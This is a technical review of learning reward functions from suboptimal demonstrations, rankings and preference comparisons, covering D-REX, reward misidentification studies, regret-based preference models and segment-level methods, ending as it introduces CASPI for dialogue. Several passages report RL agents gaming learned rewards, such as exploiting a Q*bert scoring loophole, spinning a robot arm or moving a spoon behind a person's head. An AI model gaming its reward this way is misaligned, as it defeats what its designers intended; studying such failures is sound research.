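The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and the right side is an upper bound on how far the agent falls short. The first term on the right covers imperfect training, which leaves the agent's behaviour different from the best policy's. The second term covers errors in the reward. These change each policy's return by at most $\|e\|_\infty$ per step, and the discount weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The factor of 2 is there because the errors affect both policies.

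Suppose γ is 0.99 and the demonstrator falls short by 10 points. If the reward is off by at most 0.02 in any state, its errors can lower the agent's score by up to 4 points, so the guarantee holds as long as imperfect training lowers it by less than 6 more. If the reward is off by 0.05 in some state, the errors alone can lower the score by 10 points, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Poor demonstrators make the condition easier to meet because they leave more room for improvement, but learning a good reward from them may also be harder. Checking the condition requires knowing the true reward.

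The theorem's condition is also stricter than necessary, because it depends on the reward's largest error in any single state, even one that no sensible policy visits. Potential shaping can make that error very large without changing which policy is best. An agent can therefore do well with a reward that fails the condition, and judging by the experiments, this probably happens often.

### What a ranking adds

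Brown and colleagues then show why a ranking can reveal more about the reward than perfect behaviour does. Their example has three abstract actions, but the same argument applies to a booking system that can book the right hotel, admit that the hotel is full, or book one in the wrong city. An expert books the right hotel whenever possible. A reward of 1 for that and 0 for the other two actions fully explains this behaviour. But when the right hotel is full, an agent with this reward has no reason to prefer saying so to booking one in the wrong city. A ranking of all three outcomes rules this reward out, because it places admitting that the hotel is full above booking in the wrong city.

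In general, a complete ranking of policies includes the information that the best one beats each of the others, and adds comparisons among the others. It can therefore only shrink the set of possible rewards. With a reward that is linear in known features, each ranked pair requires

$$w^\top(\Phi_{\text{better}}-\Phi_{\text{worse}})>0,$$

which excludes all weights on one side of a plane through zero. Kim and colleagues likewise treat comparisons as linear constraints that reduce ambiguity about the reward. If each comparison excludes half of the wrong rewards that are left, the number needed to exclude $x$% of them is

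$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}.$$

For 99% this gives 6.6, so seven comparisons are enough, and they leave only 1 in 128.

This apparently fast learning has two catches. One is the assumption that each comparison halves the set of possible weights. With only two features, if all directions for the weights are equally likely, an average of one eighth of them survive seven random comparisons, because weights close to the true ones are hard to exclude.

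The other problem arises when there are many features. With 64, halving is about right, but the surviving weights have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with the true weights, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Nearly all directions in a space with that many dimensions are almost unrelated to the true one, so we can discard 99% of them and still know very little about the reward.

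Brown and colleagues point out that nobody can draw random constraints on the true reward, and offer noise as a practical substitute. But the rankings made by adding noise are far from random, because they all compare the clone's usual behaviour with something closer to chance. Thousands of them may therefore constrain the weights in much the same direction.

### Eight wins out of nine

The demonstrations came from partly trained agents. Brown and colleagues compared D-REX with the clone and with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network can barely distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. On Atari they also trained an agent with a reward of +1 for every step it stayed in the game. The table gives average true returns, and the D-REX figures come from the best of three training runs.

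| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | GAIL | +1 per step | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | – | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 85 | – | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 0.3 | 69 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 62 | 0 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −3 | −5 | −10 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 554 | 1 | 801 |
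| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 365 | 624 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong, by 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah. Its worst score was also better than the demonstrator's worst in six of the seven Atari games. GAIL did better than D-REX on Hopper, where D-REX's returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,574.

Some of these wins are less impressive when compared with the +1 per step column. As in T-REX, the agent earns some reward at every step of an Atari game. Rewarding survival alone was enough to beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. The Q*bert win is again weak evidence, because the agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, and the +1 bonus also reached a huge score.

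In Pong, both D-REX and the survival bonus did worse than the clone, probably because they favoured long games, as T-REX did. The demonstrations were also fairly good, which left less room for improvement.

Enduro and Seaquest look like better evidence for the learned reward. An agent can prolong an episode indefinitely in these games by doing nothing, so it learned nothing useful from the survival bonus. D-REX scored 248 on Enduro and 801 on Seaquest.

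But the comparison isn't entirely fair. Brown and colleagues had supplemented each game's data with four recordings of an agent doing nothing, ranked below everything else. Without these recordings, the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting small rewards. D-REX had a hint from people that idling is bad, which the agent with the survival bonus lacked. The hint can't explain everything D-REX learned, however. In Seaquest, for example, D-REX gave its lowest reward to a screen one frame before a shark destroyed the submarine.

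Li, Pan and colleagues reran D-REX with other demonstrations in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023). They averaged three training runs instead of reporting the best. D-REX clearly beat the best demonstration on HalfCheetah, Beam Rider and Q*bert, and barely beat it on Breakout (234 against 230). It fell slightly short on Hopper and Seaquest, and further short on Space Invaders and Pong. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their averages are probably a better guide to what one run of D-REX will achieve.

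### Using the shape of the noise curve

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that this throws away useful information. They consider three rollouts with increasing noise and predicted returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. If $r_1$ and $r_3$ are fixed, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at

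$$r_2=\frac{r_1+r_3}{2}.$$

The middle rollout ends up halfway between the others whether it had 50% noise or 1%.

The theorem treats each return as a number that training can set freely. In practice, a rollout with 1% noise passes through almost the same states as one with none, so a network can hardly give them very different returns. This makes the objection weaker for a real reward model than for the three free numbers, but the loss still pushes the returns towards equal spacing.

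Performance often doesn't fall in equal steps as noise increases, as D-REX assumes. Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five robot tasks. Performance usually followed an S-shaped curve, with long flat stretches and a steep drop between them. A sigmoid with four adjustable parameters explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption. The results still support the idea that noise lowers performance on average.

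Their method, self-supervised reward regression, starts with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which produces a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. It adds noise to the policy, scores the rollouts with the rough reward, and fits a sigmoid σ(η) to the scores, where η is the noise level. It then fits a new reward by minimising

$$\Big(\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)-\sigma(\eta)\Big)^2$$

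averaged over the rollouts. This is much like El Asri and colleagues' regression on dialogue scores, except that the scores come from the noise level. The smooth curve irons out random errors in the rough reward, but if that reward is wrong about the task in some consistent way, the curve will be wrong too.

Chen and colleagues fitted a reward in both ways on the same noisy rollouts. The table shows how well the learned returns correlated with the true ones. The improved rollouts come from a version of adversarial learning that they trained with noise to make its rough reward more reliable for noisy behaviour.

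| Task | Regression, improved rollouts | Ranking, improved rollouts | Regression, cloned rollouts | Ranking, cloned rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| Hopper | 0.940 | 0.880 | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.199 | 0.649 | 0.621 |

The last column is ordinary D-REX. Its failure on Hopper evidently comes from the cloned policy, because regression fails on the same rollouts and ranking works well on the improved ones. On Ant, the choice between regression and ranking matters a great deal, at least with the improved rollouts. Agents trained on the regression rewards earned 2,853, 3,298 and 3,944 on the three tasks, against 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. For both methods, though, Chen and colleagues picked from five learned rewards the one that correlated best with the true reward, which is possible only when the true reward is known.

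They had also changed Hopper and Ant so that episodes no longer ended when the robot fell. Otherwise the true return is almost proportional to episode length, and any positive constant would look like an excellent reward. Brown and colleagues tested the survival bonus only on Atari, so if their Hopper episodes ended with a fall, some of the 77% gain may have come from a reward for staying upright.

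A real robot arm learned a table tennis stroke from five demonstrations. The arm couldn't be run with random joint speeds, so Chen and colleagues added smooth random changes to the speeds. The robot returned the ball 32% faster than in the demonstrations and with more topspin. These measurements include only successful strokes, and about a quarter of its attempts failed.

### Noise is only one way to be bad

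Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, raise two objections to ranking by added noise that also apply to their own method. First, if a robot stands idle for the first two seconds, noise in those seconds does little damage, while the same noise during a difficult movement can ruin the attempt. Second, random behaviour isn't the worst possible. A random HalfCheetah more or less stays where it is. One that runs backwards does worse, but no amount of noise is likely to produce that behaviour.

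The researchers also tried weakening the learner instead of adding noise, by giving it fewer demonstrations, a smaller network or a heavier penalty on large weights. On HalfCheetah, the reward learned using the penalty had a correlation of 0.996 with the true one, and the agent scored 8,022, compared with 2,853 using noise. On Ant, all three alternatives produced agents that did worse than the average demonstration. Part of the trouble with the penalty was the ranking, because learners with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well while one with a penalty of 10 acted randomly. Weakening a learner produces more natural mistakes than adding noise, but the method assumes that weaker learners perform worse, and they don't reliably do so.

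Another worry is that the reward model learns only to detect noise. A random driver jerks the wheel, so a reward for steady steering would explain the whole ranking, and an agent trained on that reward might just park the car. Li and colleagues report that Cui, Liu and colleagues found, in *Aux-AIRL*, that self-supervised reward regression succeeds mainly because it pushes the reward toward "noise is worse", whatever the reward's exact form. That could mean that noise is a good guide to quality in these tasks, or that the tasks require little more than avoiding noise.

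Brown and colleagues have some evidence that the D-REX reward does more than detect added noise. They tested it on agents that had trained for longer than the demonstrator and acted without added noise. In most tasks its predictions still followed the true returns fairly well, whereas a reward that only detected added noise would have rated all these agents alike. But such agents act less randomly as they train, so a preference for steady behaviour could explain part of the match.

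### Learning from who did what

*Imitating the Imperfect* infers the quality of actions from differences between demonstrators instead of from noise. It assumes several demonstrators with different, unknown levels of skill, where skill is the share of their actions that come from the best policy. A network learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Suppose a skilled demonstrator acts well 90% of the time, an unskilled one 10% of the time, and both supply equal amounts of data. Then 90% of the good actions come from the skilled demonstrator, so the prediction indicates whether an action was good.

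Since nobody knows the skill levels in advance, the method starts from random values and alternates between scoring the actions and re-estimating each person's skill. The data alone don't show which group of actions is good, because swapping good and bad fits equally well, so an expert has to judge one to five actions. The scores then serve as rewards for individual steps, and the method keeps correcting them while the agent trains.

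With six demonstrators whose skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the agent earned 6,085 on Ant, compared with 1,744 for the best other method that also learned from the mixed data. When no demonstrator's skill exceeded 0.15, the agent still earned 5,932. The bad actions came from a half-trained policy, so they were realistic mistakes, and a noise detector would not have helped.

However, the experiment was also convenient in that all the demonstrators mixed the same good policy with the same bad one. Human agents at a call centre differ in style as well as skill, and a network could recognise them by their greetings. The paper doesn't compare its method with D-REX, so it is unclear which would work better on such data.

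### What noise would mean in a dialogue

None of these methods had to deal with language. A dialogue system that writes its replies word by word could add noise by choosing random words, but these would be easy to spot. If 10% of the words are random, 79% of fifteen-word replies contain at least one. A reward model could rank almost every pair correctly by checking whether the text makes sense, and it would then reward a fluent confirmation of the wrong hotel as much as one of the right hotel.

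Replacing whole turns keeps each sentence grammatical and produces dialogues similar to Sugiyama and colleagues' random sequences of dialogue acts. A reward model then has to learn which turns fit the conversation, which is more useful, but it may also learn to reward the demonstrator's habits.

Suppose the demonstrator always opens with a pleasantry, asks for a missing detail, books the right place and closes with another pleasantry. Noise replaces some turns with one of these three types at random. As ε goes from 0 to 1, the average number of pleasantries falls from 2 to 1.33, while questions and bookings each rise from 1 to 1.33. Less noisy dialogues therefore contain more pleasantries. A reward model with only one number for each type of turn gives pleasantries the highest reward, and an agent trained on it will produce nothing else.

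A reward model that takes the conversation so far as input could do better, because it might learn that bookings often come before questions in noisy dialogues. But D-REX would still favour habits, because it rewards whatever the demonstrator does more often than a random policy would. This corrects mistakes that look like noise, such as an occasional wrong turn, but reinforces mistakes the demonstrator makes every time.

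Where the noise is added also matters. *PROF* (2025) uses noisy copies of expert trajectories to choose between candidate reward functions. It leaves the last step unchanged because noise there could turn success into failure or the reverse. Noise in the final confirmation of a booking dialogue could do the same, but noise in the greeting would hardly affect the result.

Weaker learners seem a more promising source of bad dialogues. A half-trained system can write fluent replies that ignore the user's price range, which is the kind of mistake a reward model has to detect. But Chen and colleagues' trouble on Ant suggests that ranking such systems only by how much training they had received would be risky. CASPI avoids this by using an automatic metric.

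## Whether the learned reward is right at each step, 2020–2026

D-REX, T-REX and the system of Christiano and colleagues all learn a reward for each step by fitting the sums of those rewards to comparisons of longer stretches of behavior. They then train an agent on the individual rewards, which the fitting does not check. Since 2020, several groups have tested these rewards and found that even when a reward model predicts comparisons almost perfectly, an agent trained on it can perform very poorly. Some researchers have asked whether people judge by summed reward at all, and others have stopped using per-step rewards.

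### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested the method under very favourable conditions. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they trained an expert policy, mixed in varying amounts of random action, much as D-REX does, and recorded 324 trajectories. They labelled all 52,326 possible pairs using the true reward, so the labels contained no mistakes. The reward network's inputs also included every quantity that the true reward depends on.

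In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In the other tasks, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm. The last two columns of the table give each agent's return as estimated with the learned reward.

| Task | Held-out pairs predicted correctly | Success, agent trained on learned reward | Success, agent trained on true reward | Predicted return, learned-reward agent | Predicted return, true-reward agent |
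|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In every task, the less successful agent collected more of the learned reward than the successful one did, so the problem was the learned reward, not the reinforcement learning algorithm.

In the feeding task, for example, the true reward penalises $|x|$, where $x$ is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth and is negative behind it. Most recorded attempts approached from the front, where $|x|$ and $x$ are the same, and the network learned to penalise $x$ itself. This gave a spoon behind the mouth a better score than one at the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. The held-out trajectories came from the same kind of noisy expert, so they contained few approaches from behind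 and could hardly reveal the mistake.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Recorded states with a high reward had slightly higher joint speeds on average, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed. This caused little error on the recordings, where speeds varied modestly. But an agent can spin the arm far faster than in any recording, and the learned reward for that speed then outweighs the penalty for missing the target.

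Removing inputs that have no bearing on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, drastically improved performance on Reacher. It didn't help on Feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward depends on. Missing inputs also lowered performance. When the Feeding reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of attempts. An agent with the same limited inputs succeeded in 99% when it trained on the true reward. El Asri and colleagues had found a mild form of this problem in their call logs.

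Accuracy was a poor guide even for choosing between reward models. Tien and colleagues report models with 99.5% validation accuracy that led to worse behaviour than models trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy. They also measured how far learned rewards were from the true one using EPIC, a distance that ignores potential shaping and scale. The result depended a great deal on which steps they checked. A Feeding reward trained on an imperfect simulated judge's labels was closer to the true reward than one trained on perfect labels on the recorded steps (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the steps that agents visited during training (0.164 against 0.130).

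Two remedies failed. The first was to penalise the agent for leaving the recorded states, which a second network learned to recognise. The agent exploited that network too, and performance got even worse. The second was to keep collecting comparisons. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues took 10 new trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, retrained, and repeated this 50 times. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the robots still performed poorly. Ibarz and colleagues, by contrast, found that continued feedback repairs reward hacking in Atari games, and it isn't clear what explains the difference.

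HalfCheetah was an exception. With all 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward correctly gave a higher score to the agent trained on the true reward than to the agent trained on the learned one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to a very simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs. T-REX and D-REX had some of their clearest successes on HalfCheetah, which may be weak evidence about tasks with more complicated goals. Itch scratching, for example, requires contact at a new spot without too much force. The network's inputs already contained all the information needed to infer this, but performance rose sharply only after the researchers added an input that directly signalled a successful scratch.

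*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares such errors with a known failure in the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents learn to run right instead of fetching it. Those agents had a correct reward throughout training, so a correct reward at every step wouldn't prevent all such mistakes.

### Good agents with bad rewards

Conversely, an agent can perform well even though its learned reward couldn't be used to train another agent. Ibarz and colleagues had noticed this when they froze their Atari rewards. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* to this problem, using synthetic comparisons.

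In HalfCheetah, one experiment varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Each learned reward was then frozen and used to train new agents from scratch, 50 for each setting. When the first agent trained longer, it performed better, but the new agents trained on the resulting reward performed worse.

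McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is the mix of clips in the comparisons. A well-trained agent mostly runs fast, so nearly all its clips show good running and few show the change from stumbling to running. The reward model therefore has little data on stumbling, which is how a new agent starts. They saw no such trend in small environments with a limited number of states.

One of those small environments has two rooms joined by a doorway, with a reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent seldom visited the outer room, so the comparisons barely constrained the rewards there. A single network sometimes gave a state in the outer room a higher reward than any state in the inner room. Some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost no reward. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least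 as well as the first.

Averaging works here because separate networks rarely assign a mistakenly high reward in the same place. If their errors were independent, the average of five networks would have a typical error less than half that of a single network. Averaging probably wouldn't have helped the feeding robot, since all five networks would have been trained on the same one-sided approaches. It made no difference to the first agent, so the usual evaluation would not have shown its benefit.

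McKinney and colleagues argue that a learned reward hasn't captured the task if it can't be used to train a new agent, and that a method producing such a reward is better described as learning a policy with a reward's help. Such a method may be good enough for someone who only wants the agent trained while the reward was being learned. T-REX always trains a new agent on a frozen reward, so it needs a reward that works for new agents.

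### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Even a perfect fit could give the wrong step rewards if people don't judge by the sum. Knox and colleagues compare two formulas for the probability that a person prefers segment $\xi_1$ to segment $\xi_2$:

$$P_{\text{sum}}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in\xi_1}r_t-\sum_{t\in\xi_2}r_t\Big),\qquad P_{\text{regret}}=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(\xi_2)-\text{regret}(\xi_1)\big),$$

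$$\text{regret}(\xi)=\sum_{t\in\xi}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

$V^*(s)$ is the highest return an agent can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest it can expect if it first takes action $a$. Each term in the regret is therefore what an action costs compared with the best one available. If chance plays no part, the intermediate values cancel and the regret becomes

$$V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big[\sum_{t\in\xi} r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big].$$

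Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and two clips both begin five steps from the goal. In one, the agent takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps from it. In the other, it takes two steps away and ends seven steps from it. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the first formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The regrets are −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the second formula gives the clip that approaches the goal a 98% chance, and most people would surely choose it too.

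The formulas also give different results when luck is involved. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high sum of rewards, but it also has high regret because it was still a poor decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is worded.

The researchers tested the formulas with a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep costs 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks change the total slightly. Participants learned these amounts, played the game, and then compared clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained.

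The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for the sum and 0.69 for guessing. The regret formula gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, against 54% for the sum. This is a real but modest improvement, and neither formula predicted individual choices well. Pairs with the same difference in summed reward provide stronger evidence that the sum leaves something out, because people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

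Both formulas always led to near-optimal policies with about 180 choices or more, but with roughly 18 to 90, the regret formula did so more often than the sum formula. Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to help the sum formula, which led to worse results than a random policy without that data.

Unlimited comparisons made by regret provably determine which policies are best, even if the judge is perfectly consistent. The theorem guarantees a reward with the same best policies as the true reward, but not the correct reward for each step.

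The regret formula is harder to use, however. $V^*$ and $Q^*$ depend on the reward, so in principle the learner has to solve the whole task again for every candidate reward. For rewards that are linear in known features, Knox and colleagues avoided this by approximating the values with a set of policies prepared in advance. The formula also assumes that people can recognise the best action, which they often can't do in a complex task.

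Most researchers fit sums anyway, so it matters what they learn if people actually judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines this case. Both formulas compare sums of one number per step, so the fitted "reward" for a step becomes its regret with the sign reversed, known as the optimal advantage. Without chance, this equals

$$r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t),$$

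which is the true reward after potential shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, so the best policies stay the same.

A learned reward that actually represents each action's advantage can be more convenient than the true reward. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and all others have less, so an agent can choose well by looking only one step ahead. But comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the zero point, so the best actions may score slightly above 0, and the agent may then keep collecting reward and never finish the task.

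*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the sum of rewards remains appealing because it is simpler to learn with and much research builds on it. The paper tries to influence people to judge by whichever formula the algorithm assumes. Christiano and colleagues had done something similar when they told judges to consider only the events visible in a clip.

### One value for the whole segment

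If a reward model is reliable only for segments, one can simply use it on segments. Taranovic and colleagues do this in PAWS. They start with the usual approach, fitting a network $A(s,a)$ so that its sums over segments explain the comparisons. (They interpret its values as advantages, following Knox and colleagues.) Then they train the policy to copy the recorded actions, weighting each by the total of the segment it came from. The policy π maximises

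$$\sum_{\xi}\;\sum_{t\in\xi}\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(\xi)}{\lambda}\Big)\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad A(\xi)=\sum_{t\in\xi}A(s_t,a_t).$$

Suppose three segments have totals of 2, 1 and 0, and λ is 1. Their weights are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the policy copies every action in the best segment 7.4 times as strongly as those in the worst. A smaller λ concentrates the weight on fewer segments. PAWS chooses λ to reach a target for the effective number of segments, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is about 2 in this example. For robot manipulation, the researchers set the target to 10% of the data.

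They tested PAWS on 10 manipulation tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button, using a simulated expert's comparisons of 64-step segments. The table gives average success rates when the policy used the segment's total and when it used each step's own value. The researchers tried two types of network for $A$.

| Comparisons | Segment totals, simple network | Single steps, simple network | Segment totals, Transformer | Single steps, Transformer |
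|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 40% | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | 78% | 67% | 78% | 63% |

Plain behavioural cloning reached 57% on the larger dataset, so single-step values contained some useful information, but segment totals were much better. In another test, Taranovic and colleagues trained the Transformer on 64-step segments and then shortened the segments used to update the policy. Success fell from 78.2% at 64 steps to 75.8% at 32, 69.9% at 16 and 64.3% at 8. Ten people labelled 50 pairs each for two of the tasks. With their labels, the better version of PAWS opened the door in 86% of attempts, compared with 77% for the best rival method, but there was hardly any difference on the button task.

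The data suited PAWS because each segment came from one of four policies of different quality, so a good segment consisted mostly of good actions. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that PAWS is less effective when segments mix good and bad actions, and that weights for single steps would probably do better if quality varied from one action to the next. In a conversation with eleven faultless turns and one with a misread date, for example, PAWS would give all twelve turns the same low weight.

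*SP3O*, published in August 2026, goes further and has no reward model. In each round, the current policy produces trajectories, and a program cuts them into segments and pairs these at random. Several judges compare each pair. If a share $p$ of them prefers the first segment, the estimated difference in value is

$$D=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For example, if 73% prefer it, $D$ is about 1. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in reverse. Leaving aside some terms that keep the updates small, the policy then changes in the direction

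$$D\Big[\sum_{t\in\xi_1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\sum_{t\in\xi_2}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The update is like an ordinary reward model's, except that it changes the probabilities of actions instead of their rewards. All actions in a segment still get equal credit.

The method assumes that judges add the reward in a segment to the reward the current policy would probably receive afterwards. This is less demanding than judging by regret, because judges need to understand only the policy they are watching, not the best possible one. The paper proves that, if this assumption holds and the judgements are accurate, comparing segments changes the policy in the same direction as improving its full return.

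*SP3O* tested its method, which compares segments of trajectories, against three methods that compare whole trajectories. The tests used three simulated robots and segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps. The new method's advantage grew with episode length. In the longest episodes, at least one of the three segment lengths beat all three other methods on every robot, although picking the best of three favours the new method somewhat.

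The simulated judge's more important advantage was access to the rest of each episode. When it compared two 5-step clips, it calculated the value of the future from the rewards that the agent actually collected after each clip. A person who sees only the clips would have to guess how each episode turned out, and much of the credit assignment would depend on that guess.

The method also needs a very large number of answers. With episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 20, it takes 2,250 pairs per update to show the judge as many steps as the main competing methods do. The experiments used 50 simulated answers per pair and 100 updates, for a total of more than 11 million answers. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons per robot task to train a reward model. Such a model may be wrong at many steps, but it can be trained on a few hundred answers and used millions of times.

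Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, also do without a reward model. Their basic method compares two actions in the same state, so it doesn't have to divide credit among steps. However, the judge has to foresee where each action leads, and in most of their experiments an algorithm's estimates of future reward replaced the judge.

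### When labels for whole trajectories are enough

These failures seem to conflict with the result of Jia and colleagues, who prove that total rewards are enough to learn a good policy. In their analysis, the learner fits a reward $\hat r$ to the totals of $n$ recorded trajectories by least squares. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected return of a policy π, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the return that the fitted reward predicts. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

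$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$H$ is the number of steps, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards, one of which must be the true reward. The symbol ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The coverage ratio $C(\pi)$ is large if $\pi$ often does things that are rare in the recordings.

Surprisingly, coverage of single steps is enough. Suppose a task has 12 steps with two actions each, the actions don't affect which state comes next, and the recorded actions are chosen at random. A policy that always takes the first action takes it twice as often as it appears in the recordings, so $C$ is 2. But the policy produces the same sequence of 12 actions every time, and that sequence appears on average in only one of every 4,096 recorded trajectories. Earlier analyses that relied on coverage of whole trajectories would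 have required far more data.

Coverage also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict Tien and colleagues' experiments. Their recordings contained no arm spinning at such speeds, so $C$ was effectively infinite for the agent that learned to spin. When the reward is frozen, the guarantee needs data that cover every policy the training might choose, including bad ones that the reward scores too highly, so covering only the best policy wouldn't have helped. This condition is very hard to meet with a large neural network.

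Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, weaken the coverage requirement with an algorithm that chooses a separate reward for each policy it considers, instead of fixing one in advance. The chosen reward fits the recorded totals reasonably well but makes the policy look as poor as possible compared with the recorded behaviour. This keeps the algorithm from favouring a policy merely because the data don't show what it does, so the data need to cover only the best policy. The 5th percentile in B-REX, which exposed the idle Beam Rider agent, rests on a similar idea.

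They also work out how many trajectories are needed when each has only one label. If a task has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, coming within ε of the best return takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, $H$ times as many as with a label for every step. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the number by 16, or by 4 if the acceptable error doubles too. No algorithm can avoid this requirement in general, even when there are only two actions and their outcomes are deterministic. Comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model give the same dependence on $H$, with additional constants.

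None of this guarantees correct rewards for single steps, because potential shaping can change those rewards without changing a policy's expected total. Jia and colleagues show that this freedom can be useful. If the learner can try out continuations from any point, it can use any policy's advantage as the reward for each step without changing the best policy.

Rewarding each step with the expected final result can teach an agent to drag out a conversation. Suppose a conversation is certain to succeed, and success is worth 1 point. Each turn then earns 1 point, so a two-turn conversation earns 2 points and a four-turn conversation earns 4. Rewarding each turn with its advantage, which is how much it changes the expected result, avoids this problem because every turn earns 0 and the agent gains nothing by delaying.

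All these guarantees assume that the quality of a trajectory is a sum over its steps. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step does, so the result is a product of zeros and ones. Any method that learns from recorded data may then need about $2^H$ trajectories for a task of $H$ steps, even with good coverage. That is about 4,000 for 12 steps and a billion for 30. If the recorded behaviour has an even chance of getting each step right, almost every trajectory fails, and a failure with one mistake gets the same label as a failure with ten. Booking a hotel is partly like this, since the right hotel on the wrong date is little use. A judge who compares two failed bookings and prefers the one with fewer mistakes gives more information than a record of success or failure.

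*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines when a model that learns to predict outcomes must also learn which steps were correct. This depends on how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once the correctness of every step is known. If little remains, as in a proof that fails because of one false line, the model needs information about the steps to predict the outcome well. It need not have that information if a lot of uncertainty remains. For example, a booking system can handle every turn correctly and still fail because the hotel is full, and a model can learn to predict that failure from the hotel's name alone.

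## CASPI: a reward for each dialogue turn from scores of whole dialogues, 2021–2022

Developers of a booking system often have thousands of recorded conversations and a program that can score each one, but no record of which turns were responsible for the score. Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement, or CASPI, uses such scores to learn a reward for every turn. Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2021), of the software company Salesforce, introduced it in *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue*, and their 2022 version added comparisons. The method adapts Christiano and colleagues' approach to recorded data and replaces nearly all the human judges with the scoring program.

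### The benchmark and its scores

CASPI's experiments use MultiWOZ 2.0, a collection of 10,438 typed conversations between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) describes how 1,249 crowd workers produced it. Those playing the tourist followed a written goal, such as booking a four-star hotel with free wifi for three people and five nights. Those playing the clerk searched a database and entered the tourist's requirements in a form. These entries give every turn a belief state, a record of what the tourist has asked for so far. Each conversation covers one to five of seven domains, including hotels, restaurants and trains. The training set has 8,438 conversations, and the validation and test sets have 1,000 each.

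Researchers usually report three measures:

- Inform is the percentage of dialogues in which the system's last offer in every domain meets the user's requirements.
- Success is the percentage in which the system also gives all the information the user wanted, such as a phone number.
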